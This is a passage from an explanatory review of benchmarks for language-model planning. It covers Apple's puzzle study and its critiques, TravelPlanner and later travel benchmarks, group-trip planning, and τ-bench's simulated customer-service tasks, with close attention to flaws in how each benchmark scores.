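For a problem already written in PDDL, a classical planner is usually a better choice than a language model. A language model is more useful when no PDDL version exists. It can translate an ordinary description into PDDL for a planner, as GPT-5.4 did for La Malfa and colleagues, or propose plans for a verifier to check. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024) showed that adding a verifier improved o1's results and guaranteed that every plan the combined system released was correct. Such a guarantee covers only the rules in the formal description, so a plan can still violate a condition that the translation left out.

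## The puzzle tests in "The Illusion of Thinking"

A verifier can judge every move correctly and still produce a misleading score, for example if the puzzle has no solution. This happened in *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), in which Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple gave reasoning models four puzzles and enlarged each one until the models stopped solving it. They concluded that such models "fail to develop generalizable reasoning capabilities beyond certain complexity thresholds". Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models, went further in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, published in Communications of the ACM, calling it "truly embarrassing" that they could not reliably solve one of the puzzles. Most of the failures were real, but they are better evidence about carrying out long sequences of moves without error than about planning.

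### Four puzzles of adjustable size

| Puzzle | Task | Fewest moves at size *n* |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | move *n* disks from the first of three pegs to the third, one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one | 2ⁿ − 1 |
| Checker Jumping | swap *n* red and *n* blue checkers on a line with one free square, by sliding forward or jumping over one checker of the other colour | (*n* + 1)² − 1 |
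| River Crossing | take *n* actors and their *n* managers across a river in a small boat | 11 for three pairs |
| Blocks World | rearrange *n* blocks into a given stack | roughly proportional to *n* |

A simulator checked each answer move by move, as PlanBench's verifier does, and accepted solutions that took more moves than necessary. Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size and could write up to 64,000 tokens (words or parts of words) per attempt. "The Illusion of Thinking" mainly compared versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's models that used extended reasoning with versions that didn't.

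On small puzzles, the versions without extended reasoning did as well or better and used fewer tokens. The reasoning versions did better on medium-sized puzzles, and both kinds fell to about zero on large ones. DeepSeek-R1, for example, solved the eight-disk puzzle in 18.2% of its attempts and the nine-disk puzzle in almost none.

The reasoning models also wrote less as the puzzles approached the size at which the models failed, although they had plenty of tokens left. The token counts fit two interpretations. Shojaee and colleagues took the drop as a sign of a basic limit, while Lawrence Chan of METR, quoted in The Decoder, saw it as good judgement, because working through thousands of error-prone moves by hand is a poor strategy.

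### River crossings that nobody could solve

In River Crossing, no actor may be with another actor's manager unless their own manager is there too. (The study calls the managers "agents".) With two actor-manager pairs and a boat that holds two, five crossings are enough: pair 2 crosses, manager 2 rows back, both managers cross, manager 1 rows back, and pair 1 crosses.

The original study used a boat for three whenever there were more than three pairs. In a comment that circulated widely, Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, pointed out that six or more pairs cannot cross in such a boat. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, give the general condition. With *n* pairs and a boat for *k*, a solution exists if and only if

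*k* ≥ 4 or *n* ≤ 2*k* − 1.

A boat that holds two people can therefore get at most three pairs across the river, and one that holds three can get at most five across. A boat that holds four can get any number across, because two pairs can cross, one pair can bring the boat back, and this can repeat until everyone is over. Every actor stays with their own manager the whole time, so nobody breaks the rule.

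A model that correctly answered that six pairs could not cross got the same zero as a model that broke the rules. This is a clear failure of task validity. A benchmark can include impossible tasks on purpose, as some customer-service tests do, but then its scoring has to reward a refusal. Lawsen did not report how many of the zeros were correct refusals. There may have been few, because o1-preview wrote full plans for more than half of the unsolvable Blocksworld problems it received.

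In the revised paper, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the cases with six or more pairs. They cite a shift in "puzzle dynamics" and do not acknowledge that these cases had no solution. Their main defence is that the models mostly failed from three pairs onwards, where a solution takes only 11 crossings. This is a good defence of the result for those models, because their scores had already reached zero before the impossible cases began.

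It is a much weaker defence of a general claim about reasoning models. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues reran the puzzle with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They used only solvable cases, with 2 to 100 pairs, and ran each case ten times. The model had little trouble when the boat held two or four people, and it reliably got 100 pairs across in a four-person boat. It did worst with five pairs and a three-person boat.

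The success with 100 pairs is less impressive than it sounds, because repeatedly taking two pairs over and bringing one pair back solves the puzzle in 197 crossings without any search. With a three-person boat, the puzzle is solvable for at most five pairs, and few sequences of crossings solve the five-pair case. The number of pairs is therefore a poor measure of difficulty. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues draw the same conclusion, but they mistakenly describe cases with more than five pairs and a three-person boat as having more solutions. By their own condition, those cases have none.

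Blocks World had a smaller mismatch between instruction and scoring. Lawsen noted that the prompt asked for the shortest solution, which is much harder to find than a valid one, while the simulator accepted any valid solution. A model that followed the instruction would have done extra work for no credit. The revised paper's prompt no longer asks for the shortest solution.

### The length of a Tower of Hanoi answer

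Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. To move *n* disks, one has to move the top *n* − 1 out of the way, move the largest, and then move the other *n* − 1 back on top of it. At Lawsen's estimate of ten tokens per move, the final list alone takes up this much of the 64,000-token limit:

| Disks | Moves | Tokens | Share of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 4% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 16% |
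| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 64% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 128% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | 512% |

No model could have written out the 15-disk solution in the required form, however well it understood the puzzle. Failures with 13 or more disks are therefore not evidence about reasoning, and Shojaee and colleagues removed those sizes from the revised paper. But the models were already failing at eight or nine disks, where the solution is easily short enough to write out.

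Lawsen's first version seemed to explain those failures too. Lawsen assumed that a model rewrites its whole list of moves after every step, which would exhaust the limit at six or seven disks. Readers objected that models don't do this. In the corrected version, Lawsen concedes that the collapse comes well before the limit and suggests instead that models choose to stop early. The evidence is a model's remark, from someone else's replication, that it would stop "to avoid making this too long".

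Some models may have cut their lists of moves short, but that can't account for most of the failures, because a shortened list would still contain only correct moves. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255, and with ten disks, within about the first 100 of 1,023.

In their rerun, Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested the length explanation more directly by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, with each request starting from the position the last one had reached. The model still failed consistently from about eight disks. Two copies of the model taking turns did even worse. They began to struggle at four disks, and usually cycled through legal moves without making progress.

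The Decoder reports that Lawsen wrote the comment partly with the model Claude Opus 4 and later called it a joke filled with errors. Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, reproduces a post in which Lawsen describes it as "obvious satire" that readers could not tell from real submissions. Shin (2025) had discussed it as research by Anthropic staff and had to publish a correction. The point about River Crossing doesn't depend on Lawsen's intentions, because it rests on an established mathematical result. But the comment's own calculations and experiments deserve little weight without other support.

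### Small errors over many moves

Lawsen also calculates the chance that a model gets every token of a long answer right. If it gets each token right with probability *p*, the chance of getting all *T* tokens right is *p*ᵀ. For *T* = 10,000, about the length of a ten-disk solution, this is about 37% when *p* = 0.9999 and below 0.005% when *p* = 0.999. This calculation is easy to misread as Lawsen's explanation for the collapse.

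The formula assumes that every token is equally likely to be wrong, that errors are independent, and that the model never corrects a mistake. Lawsen rejects the last assumption. A model can notice and repair an error while it reasons, but the simulator fails the answer if the final list contains even one illegal move.

Applying the formula to moves instead of tokens shows that accuracy can collapse even if each move is as reliable as before. An extra disk doubles the number of moves, which squares the chance of success. A model that solved 80% of puzzles at one size would solve 64% with one more disk, then about 41%, 17% and 3% with each further disk.

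Accuracy sometimes fell more steeply than that. Marcus notes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded in fewer than 80% of its attempts with seven disks and almost none with eight, although the formula gives a success rate of up to 64% for eight. Claude also made its first mistake earlier with 12 disks (before move 50) than with ten (after move 100). At a constant error rate, the average position of the first mistake would be about the same for both.

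Shojaee and colleagues tried to rule out chance errors by running DeepSeek-R1 at temperature zero, which makes a model always choose its most likely next token. It still collapsed, at eight disks instead of nine. Random choice among tokens was therefore not the main cause, but errors could still have accumulated, because a model's most likely token can also be wrong.

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, found that the formula for independent errors fits such results poorly. They propose that small inaccuracies in attention, the mechanism by which a model picks out the relevant earlier text, build up together until they cross a threshold. For a task of length *c*, the predicted accuracy is

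Pr(*X* < *q* / (*rc*²)),

where *r* is a noise rate, *q* is roughly the number of ways in which the answer can plausibly go wrong, and *X* is the sum of *q* squared standard normal variables. Accuracy stays near 100% while *c* is small and then drops, without the steady loss from the first step that independent errors would cause. The curve fitted most of their results on eight tasks and about 200,000 prompts, though it failed completely for ordinary addition by Gemini 2.5 Pro.

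One of the tasks was a version of the Tower of Hanoi. Raju and Netrapalli asked for the first *c* moves of a ten-disk solution and labelled the disks at random, so that a memorised answer would be wrong. They also supplied a rule for which disk to move at each step, but accuracy still collapsed. The good fit alone is modest evidence for their mechanism, since other processes could produce a similar curve. The experiment is stronger evidence because the rule left almost nothing to plan, so the errors must have come from carrying it out.

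### What happened when the models had the algorithm

Shojaee and colleagues also put an algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi in the prompt, and the models still failed at about the same puzzle size. This is one of their more important findings, because following a method should be easier than devising one. Critics replied that the models probably already knew this famous algorithm, so including it added no new information. The revised paper therefore adds the same test for Checker Jumping, a less familiar puzzle, where the algorithm did not help either.

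However, the algorithm for Checker Jumping is a blind search that tries each possible move in turn and backs up when it gets stuck. Working through it by hand can take far more steps than the solution, which has only 24 moves for four checkers of each colour, so it is no surprise that the algorithm didn't help. The Tower of Hanoi result is sounder, and Raju and Netrapalli's experiment supports it, but it concerns how accurately models follow steps rather than how well they choose them.

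Lawsen asked four models to write a short program that prints the moves for the 15-disk puzzle, instead of listing the moves themselves. Lawsen reports very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, but from too few trials to give a reliable rate. Shojaee and colleagues object to programs and other tools because standard code for these puzzles is probably in the training data. They compare using tools to a student using software in an exam on integration. Their objection is reasonable if the aim is to test what a model can work out unaided. But an agent normally has tools, so a score obtained without them is a poor guide to whether it could solve the puzzle.

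Correcting errors during the solution also changes the result. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that completed the 20-disk puzzle, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Each model call produced one step. The system discarded answers that looked unreliable and accepted the first remaining answer to lead by a set number of votes. The rerun with Gemini 2.5 Pro had also divided the puzzle into short requests, but without this voting. The million-step result reflects the scaffold as much as the model, and it shows that a system can complete a long solution when one error no longer makes the rest of it fail.

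### Results from 2026

Newer models solve larger versions of these puzzles but still fail at some size. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models without tools on nine puzzles, including three of Apple's. In the Tower of Hanoi, all six solved the two easiest levels, but only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 still succeeded at level 4. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Pro did best in River Crossing, and GPT-5 Pro got further than the others in Checker Jumping. The paper reports results by difficulty level, which makes them hard to compare with Apple's disk counts.

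Utsho and colleagues interpret an abrupt fall in performance as a sign of pattern matching, because they expect genuine reasoning to decline gradually. But under their own formula for compounding errors, small slips lead to a sharp fall whatever kind of reasoning produced the moves. They also record a "collapse" when a model gives no complete, readable answer within its token budget, which mixes reasoning errors with problems of length and format. Their program for checking Checker Jumping solutions can accept illegal ones, because it requires only that a jump pass over an occupied square, while the rules require that square to hold a checker of the other colour.

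The Apple study's narrower finding has therefore held up. Without tools, the reasoning models of early 2025 made mistakes in long sequences well before they ran out of space, even when they had a correct method. The study's broader claim of a fundamental limit on reasoning has not held up, because Gemini 2.5 Pro solved much larger river crossings than those the earlier models had failed, and the Tower of Hanoi failures could come from either poor planning or imperfect execution. The sizes at which models fail have also changed. DeepSeek-R1 collapsed at 30 blocks in Apple's Blocks World, but Gemini 3.1 Pro later did well on Blocksworld tasks with as many as 477 blocks.

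## TravelPlanner and the travel benchmarks that followed it

Nobody has written down all the rules for planning a trip, so TravelPlanner, the best-known benchmark for the task, uses 13 rules that a program can check, such as staying within the budget and never eating at the same restaurant twice. The best scores rose from 0.6% in early 2024 to more than 90% by 2025. Most of that rise came from software with the benchmark's rules built in, so it is weaker evidence of language models' planning ability than it appears.

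### Requests, database and modes

*TravelPlanner* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contains 1,225 requests for trips of three, five or seven days. Three-day trips visit one city, and longer trips visit two or three cities in the same state. The researchers chose the cities, dates and requirements largely at random, and GPT-4 turned each combination into a request in plain English. Twenty graduate students then wrote a valid plan for every request, so all the requests are solvable. The benchmark uses 45 requests for training, 180 for validation (trying out a system during development) and 1,000 for the final test.

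The agent can use only a fixed database of about 3.8 million flights, 9,552 restaurants, 5,303 attractions and 5,064 places to stay, so every agent has the same options. A real restaurant counts as made up if it is missing from the database.

TravelPlanner tests agents in two modes. In the two-stage mode, the agent has 30 steps to find information with six search tools, keep notes and write the plan. In the sole-planning mode, the researchers choose the cities and give the agent details of the relevant flights, rooms and restaurants. Comparing results from the two modes shows how much of the failure comes from searching and how much from planning.

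A plan must meet two kinds of constraint. Hard constraints are the needs stated in the request: the budget and, in the more difficult requests, a room type, a house rule such as "no pets", a cuisine or a means of transport. The eight commonsense constraints apply to every trip but are never stated in the request. GPT-4-Turbo extracts the flights, meals and rooms from the agent's written plan, and a program then checks them, so an extraction error can produce a wrong verdict even when the program works correctly.

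### One itinerary, scored

Suppose two people want to travel from Columbus to Chicago for three days. They have $1,100 to spend and want a private room. The agent books flights both ways and one room for two nights, and plans a museum visit on the first day and an aquarium visit on the second. It chooses the same Italian restaurant for dinner on both evenings.

| Constraint | The plan | Verdict |
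|---|---|---|
| *Commonsense* | | |
| Everything is in the database | all bookings found | pass |
| No essential information is missing | every night has a room | pass |
| Activities are in that day's city | all in Chicago | pass |
| The route makes sense | Columbus, Chicago, Columbus | pass |
| No restaurant appears twice | same restaurant for both dinners | fail |
| No attraction appears twice | one museum, one aquarium | pass |
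| Means of transport do not conflict | flights only | pass |
| The stay meets the room's minimum | two nights, minimum two | pass |
| *Hard* | | |
| Budget | $1,020 of $1,100 | pass |
| Room type | private | pass |

The micro pass rate is the share of individual constraints met, pooled over all plans. The macro pass rate is the share of plans that meet every constraint of a given kind. If *P* is the set of plans and *C*ₚ the set of constraints that apply to plan *p*, then

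micro = (constraints passed, summed over *P*) / (Σ |*C*ₚ|, summed over *P*)

macro = (plans that pass all of *C*ₚ) / |*P*|.

The Chicago plan has a commonsense micro rate of 7/8, or 87.5%, but a commonsense macro rate of 0%. Its micro and macro rates for hard constraints are both 100%. The final pass rate counts only plans that meet every constraint of both kinds, so one repeated dinner gives this plan a score of zero even though it meets nine of its ten constraints.

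Xie and colleagues saw this pattern across the whole test set when they tried a greedy search, a simple program that always takes the cheapest option. It met 72.0% of the commonsense constraints, but none of its 1,000 plans met all eight.

The gap between the micro and macro rates is, on its own, weak evidence for Xie and colleagues' view that agents fail to consider several constraints together, because unrelated mistakes would also produce a gap. Multiplying GPT-4-Turbo's pass rates for the eight commonsense constraints in the sole-planning mode gives the macro rate expected from unrelated mistakes, which is 8% to 14% depending on the difficulty of the requests. The actual macro rate was slightly higher, at 15.2%.

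The pass rates for individual constraints are better evidence. GPT-4-Turbo never repeated an attraction, but it kept to the budget in only 25% to 37% of plans and met the minimum-stay requirement in only 29% to 37%. An agent can't check either constraint from a single booking, because both depend on other choices in the trip.

### From 0.6% to more than 90%

The agent using GPT-4-Turbo, the best model tested in 2024, had a final pass rate of 0.6% when it searched for information itself and 4.4% when it was given the information. The later gains are easier to explain if we know what each system received besides the model. The following results come from Xie and colleagues and three later papers: *ATLAS* by Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2025), *TriFlow* (2025) and *State-Centric Decision Process* by Jeong, Masukawa and colleagues (2026).

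| Model | What the system adds | Final pass rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | search tools only | 0.6% | Xie and colleagues |
| GPT-4-Turbo | all the information needed | 4.4% | Xie and colleagues |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | search tools only | 20.6% | Choi and colleagues |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | repeated checking and searching | 44.4% | Choi and colleagues |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | the same, plus two of the benchmark's rules | 59.4% | Choi and colleagues |
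| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | search tools only | 7.2% | Jeong and colleagues |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | options filtered by the rules | 61.7% | Jeong and colleagues |
| GPT-4o | options filtered by the rules | 65.6% | Jeong and colleagues |
| GPT-4o | separate search, planning and revision stages | 91.1% | *TriFlow* |
| GPT-4 | a solver with the rules written in | 93.9% | cited by Choi and colleagues |

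The rise from 0.6% to 20.6% is the best estimate of what better models contributed, because both results used ReAct, a simple scaffold in which a model alternates between reasoning and calling tools. The comparison is imperfect because Choi and colleagues allowed up to 120 tool calls. They also report 17.8% in another table for what appears to be the same baseline, so differences of a few points mean little.

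ATLAS, their own scaffold, raised the rate to 44.4% without being given the benchmark's rules. It divides the work among several copies of a model. One searches, one lists the constraints it can infer, one writes a plan, one checks it, and one works out what further information would help if no valid plan seems possible. Up to three rounds of checking brought the rate to 31.1%, and letting the system go back and search again added 13 points. The gain comes from the scaffold, but the method could work for other kinds of plan. On the 1,000 test tasks, ATLAS reached only 35.0%. That drop is larger than chance would usually produce, so its design may have suited the validation tasks especially well.

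*Can We Rely on LLM Agents to Draft Long-Horizon Plans?* (Chen, Pesaranghader and colleagues, 2024) measured how much knowing the rules helps by having GPT-4-Turbo revise plans after different kinds of feedback. When TravelPlanner's checking program gave feedback on the commonsense constraints, the final pass rate rose from 7.2% to 13.9% over four rounds. When GPT-4-Turbo wrote the feedback, the rate ended at 6.7%, because the model missed real errors and objected to plans that had none.

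Jeong and colleagues go further by having their system remove every option that would break the budget or another constraint before the model chooses. The model then selects "among guaranteed-feasible candidates rather than checking constraints itself". With this filter, a small model's score rose from 7.2% to 61.7%, and replacing the small model with GPT-4o added only four points. The score therefore depends far more on the scaffold than on which of the two models is used.

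Hao and colleagues' solver approach leaves the model with even less planning to do. GPT-4 translates the request into formal conditions, and a solver (a program that searches for values meeting those conditions) finds the plan. *TripScore* (2025) cites a result of 97% for this approach. Choi and colleagues put it at 93.9% and object that the approach depends on knowing the benchmark's constraints in advance.

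Writing known rules into software is sensible for a travel company, but it means the score mainly measures whether the model can pick out the budget, dates and room type from a request that GPT-4 composed from a short list of such items. The score is not evidence that the model could plan a trip under rules nobody had programmed.

These results don't show what a leading model from late 2026 could do without such help. The strongest model tested with only search tools was Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 2025, and the low score of the newer Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite reflects its small size. Some recent systems still score far below the solver. *LLM-based Personalized Travel Planner* (2026) reports that adding a revision step raised the final pass rate from 25% to 35% in one set-up and from 20% to 45% in another. A TravelPlanner score is hard to interpret unless its source explains which rules the system received.

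### Which rules a traveller would recognise

Most travellers would recognise TravelPlanner's constraints on budget, rooms and minimum stay, and its rule that restaurants must be in the city being visited. The ban on repeating a restaurant is odd, since people often go back to a place they liked. The benchmark also treats a flight and "self-driving" in the same trip as a conflict, although many people fly somewhere and rent a car. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that their commonsense rules rest on their own consensus and that other people may define common sense differently.

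These two rules have a large effect on scores. When Choi and colleagues told ATLAS about them, its successful plans rose from 80 to 107 out of 180. So about a quarter of the earlier failures disappeared once the system knew two rules it had no good reason to guess. The benchmark had correctly failed those plans under its own rules, but the failures were a poor guide to whether a traveller would have been satisfied.

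The same study moved the task from the closed database to live Google searches. It dropped the constraints on room type ("private room") and house rules ("no parties") because ordinary searches rarely return this information. Choi and colleagues call these constraints "unrealistic", but travellers do care about both. The study kept the bans on repeated restaurants and mixed transport. Dropping the constraints made the task possible with the available search tool, but it did not bring the rules closer to what travellers want.

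On its first attempt at the live task, ATLAS produced an acceptable plan 26.1% of the time. After two rounds of feedback it reached 83.9%, compared with 58.9% for ReAct and 27.2% for a single agent doing all the work. The feedback named each constraint the plan had broken, so the 83.9% figure applies to a user who notices every violation. In a separate check, a judge found no invented details in 92.2% of ATLAS's final plans, but the judge was the same model that had written them, with its own search tool.

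The scoring also mixes planning errors with other problems. If a plan omits or invents important details, the program can't meaningfully check its hard constraints, and Choi and colleagues list such plans among the hard-constraint failures. One invented hotel can therefore make an agent look as if it had ignored the traveller's wishes. Formatting errors also affect scores. When Jeong and colleagues reran three simple scaffolds, including ReAct, 12% to 18% of the outputs were malformed. Their own system cannot produce malformed plans, so part of its lead over the baselines comes from avoiding formatting errors rather than from choosing better trips.

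A plan can meet every rule and still be a bad one. *TravelEval* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compares two plans that both satisfy the request, one of which zigzags across the city. TravelPlanner would give them the same score. TravelEval simulates the whole trip, including queues and the journey from the previous night's hotel, and uses 22 measures of accuracy, compliance, time, distance, cost and enjoyment. Across its 1,150 requests, as preferences accumulated, agents tended to stay within budget but leave out what the traveller had asked to see or eat, a trade-off that a single pass rate would not show.

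### Optimisation, impossible requests and unstated preferences

TravelPlanner requires a daily plan but not an hourly one, so an agent can pass without working out whether the traveller has time for everything. *DeepPlanning* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) requires a schedule to the minute with a cost for every item. Its 120 travel tasks, each in Chinese and English, include obstacles that the agent discovers only by searching, such as a museum that closes on the planned day or a flight with too few seats. A small change can affect the rest of the trip. Moving the museum visit to Tuesday, for example, may require a different lunch, a different taxi and a later train.

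The researchers built each task backwards from a solution and adjusted the database until exactly one optimal plan remained. The travel score checks eight areas of common sense through 21 tests, and then every personal requirement, but it doesn't compare the agent's plan with the optimal one. The travel tasks therefore test optimisation only through requirements such as finding the highest-rated restaurant nearby. The benchmark's 120 shopping tasks test it more directly, because the agent's basket has to match the best combination of products and coupons exactly.

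| Model, with extended reasoning | Average of commonsense and personal scores | Fully correct travel plans |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 85.8% | 35.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 75.1% | 22.7% |
| GPT-5 | 72.3% | 18.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62.4% | 5.9% |

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues conclude that agents struggle to combine correct steps into a coherent whole, but as with TravelPlanner, the gap between the two columns doesn't establish this. GPT-5.2 averaged 88.5% across the eight commonsense areas and met all the personal requirements in 83.3% of tasks. If its errors were independent, about 31% of its plans would be fully correct, close to the actual 35.0%. The low pass rate still matters to travellers, because one bad connection can strand them. But it could rise quickly with modest improvements in each area, so it is weak evidence of how far models are from planning such trips reliably.

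Every TravelPlanner request has a solution and states all of the traveller's wishes. Real requests often leave out preferences or ask for something impossible. Someone who wants "a relaxing weekend in Hangzhou" may not think to mention that they hate early mornings, and someone else may ask for a direct train that doesn't exist. TravelBench, the benchmark in *Beyond Itinerary Planning* (2025), covers both cases with requests and preferences from real use. In some tasks the agent has all the information it needs, in others it has to draw out preferences through conversation, and in the rest it should recognise that it can't do what the user wants. The agent uses ten travel tools, whose results are stored to keep the test repeatable.

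A refusal can therefore be the right answer, unlike in Apple's river crossings, but an LLM judge grades the conversations. *TREK* (2026) does all its scoring with a program and distinguishes requests that fail because of the route, a place that doesn't exist, or the budget, so it's possible to tell whether an agent refused for the right reason. For solvable requests, people have verified a reference plan that earns the maximum score, which guards against tasks that no correct answer can pass. Unlike TravelBench, TREK doesn't test whether an agent can find out, over several turns, what a traveller has left unsaid.

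### Planning for a group

Agents that plan well for one traveller may still struggle with a group. According to *GroupTravelBench* by Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2026), the strongest models already approached 80% on TravelBench. GroupTravelBench has 650 tasks, in which an agent plans a trip within China for two to six people in a group chat. Each traveller has a private list of things they insist on, would like, would rather avoid or refuse. They don't volunteer these preferences, so the agent has to ask. Language models play the travellers and introduce errors of their own.

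If one person insists on a hotpot dinner and another refuses to eat hotpot, the agent can ask either of them to give way or split the group for the evening. Some travellers will compromise, but no more than twice each. For scoring, the benchmark keeps three versions of each traveller's list of preferences: the real preferences, the agent's estimate of them, and what remains after any compromise. A program can then check both what the agent learned and which travellers the final plan satisfies.

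Strong preferences are worth two points and mild ones one point, with deductions for violations. If *uᵢ* is the total for traveller *i* in a group of *N*, and the *e*-th split divides the group into *Kₑ* parts, then

group utility = (Σ *uᵢ* − Σ (*Kₑ* − 1)) / *N*

group fairness = 100 × (lowest *uᵢ*) / (highest *uᵢ*).

Suppose one plan gives three friends 10, 8 and 2 points, and another gives each of them 6. The first has higher utility (6.7 against 6) but much lower fairness (20 against 100). Neither measure is enough by itself. A plan that gave each friend only 1 point would also have a fairness of 100.

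| Model | Preferences found | Group utility | Fairness | Valid plans | LLM judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 64.0% | 10.47 | 54.2 | 8.0% | 92.3 |
| Qwen3.6-Max | 31.0% | 9.66 | 52.1 | 7.0% | 57.3 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 30.0% | 8.63 | 44.9 | 12.0% | 62.2 |
| GPT-5.1 (without extended reasoning) | 31.0% | 7.21 | 48.1 | 1.0% | 85.2 |

The judge graded the conversation and the thoughtfulness of the plan, and was instructed to ignore anything the program already checked. DeepSeek-V4-Pro could therefore do well on the judge's criteria even though 92% of its plans were invalid. If Cheng and colleagues had reported only the judge's score, the task would have looked nearly solved.

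But "invalid" is a harsh word for many of these plans. A valid plan has to pass nine checks, and by far the most common error was a missing journey within a city, such as the walk from a museum to lunch. DeepSeek-V4-Pro made this error about 42,000 times in 1,950 attempts, or more than 20 times per plan on average. Cheng and colleagues interpret this as trouble keeping track of location. An omission this regular could also mean that the model treats short journeys as too minor to list, and many travellers would not miss them. Rescoring the plans without that check would show how many were unusable.

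Agents seldom settled disagreements by negotiation. Averaged over four models, 67% of tasks ended without a successful compromise, and only 2% had two or more. Some of those 67% contained no conflict, but 77.4% of all tasks contained at least one, so at least 44% had a conflict and no compromise. DeepSeek-V4-Pro averaged 0.65 compromises per task and GPT-5.1 averaged 0.26, even though GPT-5.1 spent more rounds in conversation. These figures leave out requests that a traveller refused, and an agent can sometimes resolve a mild disagreement without a compromise, for example by visiting both the museum and the theme park. Still, Cheng and colleagues found that models often planned around an obvious conflict, and that others never learned enough about the travellers to notice one.

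Fairness fell from about 75 for pairs to about 35 for groups of six, which Cheng and colleagues attribute to the growing difficulty of coordination. Part of the decline comes from the measure itself, which compares the least and most satisfied travellers. The gap between them tends to grow with group size even if the agent treats each person no worse. The share of preferences found does not have this bias, so its drop is easier to interpret. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, it fell from 76% in pairs to 57% in groups of six. The agent also had only one chance to present a plan, whereas a real group would see the draft and complain, probably starting with the traveller who had been left out.

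## τ-bench: customer service with simulated customers

A customer-service agent has to find out what someone wants, as in GroupTravelBench, and then apply a company's rules to the request, which sometimes means refusing it. τ-bench tests this with a language model playing the customer. Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents, released the benchmark in June 2024. A program grades each conversation by comparing databases, but the scores are less reliable than a check on a Blocksworld plan. Nearly half of the original airline tasks had faults, and the simulated customers make mistakes and behave differently from people. The corrected versions are better evidence of what agents can do, but their scores still depend heavily on which model plays the customer.

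### One airline request

The original benchmark has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. In the airline tasks, the agent works with a database of 500 customers, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. It has tools for reading and changing the database, and a written policy to follow. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a corrected version of that policy. Under this policy, a passenger with a basic economy ticket can't switch flights. The agent may cancel a reservation only if the customer made it in the last 24 hours, the airline cancelled the flight, the ticket is business class, or the customer has insurance that covers the reason. The cancellation tool doesn't enforce these rules, so the agent has to check them itself.

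In one sample conversation, a customer wants to change a flight. The agent looks up the reservation and finds a basic economy ticket booked 21 hours earlier. It explains that it can't change the flight, but that the booking is recent enough to cancel and it can then book a new one. The customer decides just to cancel, and the agent calls the cancellation tool.

The scoring program then compares the final database with a stored one in which only that reservation has been cancelled. In some tasks it also searches the agent's messages for information that the customer needed. Nothing else about the conversation affects the score. If the customer had booked at noon the day before, without insurance, the ticket would have been 27 hours old and the correct result would have been an unchanged database.

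The model that plays the customer has instructions that the agent can't see. In one task, the customer wants the same flight from Chicago to Philadelphia as on an earlier trip. The customer also wants to add a second passenger unless the total exceeds $500, and will pay only with a single travel certificate. Conditions like these determine in advance how the customer responds to whatever the agent finds, so the benchmark can store a single correct end state. General guidelines also tell the model to reveal details gradually and not to make anything up.

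### When the customer also has to act

In the airline and retail tasks, the customer only talks. τ²-bench, the 2025 successor, adds technical support for mobile phones, where the customer has to do part of the work. The agent can see the customer's account but not the phone. The simulated customer has 15 tools for checking the phone and 15 for changing its settings, and may use them only when the agent asks.

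In one task, a customer's phone shows "No Service" because it is in airplane mode and its SIM card is loose. The agent asks the customer to check the connection, learns about airplane mode and has the customer turn it off. There is still no signal, so the agent asks about the SIM card and has the customer take it out and put it back. A program checks whether the phone now has service. An agent fails if it stops after the first repair, or if it knows both repairs but can't get the customer to carry them out. The task requires coordination because each of the agent's steps depends on what the customer has done and reported.

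Barres and colleagues built these tasks by combining faults from 15 groups, which gave 2,285 combinations. The benchmark uses 114 of them. For each one, a program confirmed that the listed repairs solve the problem and that the problem remains until the last repair is done. This check rules out tasks that are impossible or already solved at the start, which spoil some other benchmarks.

To measure how much harder the customer makes the task, Barres and colleagues also had the agent work alone, with control of the phone. GPT-4.1 solved 34% of the tasks with a customer and did 18 points better alone; for o4-mini, the figures were 42% and 25 points. Coordination explains only part of this gap, because the agent working alone also received a written summary of the problem and of what would count as a solution, and had no simulated customer making mistakes. But such mistakes ruined only about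 6% of the phone conversations in a sample, so having to guide the customer probably accounts for much of the gap.

Agents struggled with long tasks as well as with coordination. When they worked with a simulated customer, success fell almost to zero on tasks that needed more than seven actions. Working alone helped them less on long tasks than on short ones.

Newer models have nearly solved the phone tasks, which were the hardest domain in 2025 and are now one of the easiest. LLM Reference's *tau-bench*, a page that collects published scores, listed a best result of 95.3% as of June 2026. The German company Aleph Alpha reports that its model Kolibri-1 scores 94.7% on the phone tasks but 76.7% on airline and 69.9% on retail. A τ-bench score therefore means little unless the source names the domain.

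### Success in every attempt

A company's agent handles the same kinds of request over and over, so it matters whether the agent succeeds every time. τ-bench measures this with pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds in all *k* attempts at the same task, averaged over the tasks. If an agent succeeds with probability *p* each time and the attempts are independent, then

pass^k = *p*ᵏ.

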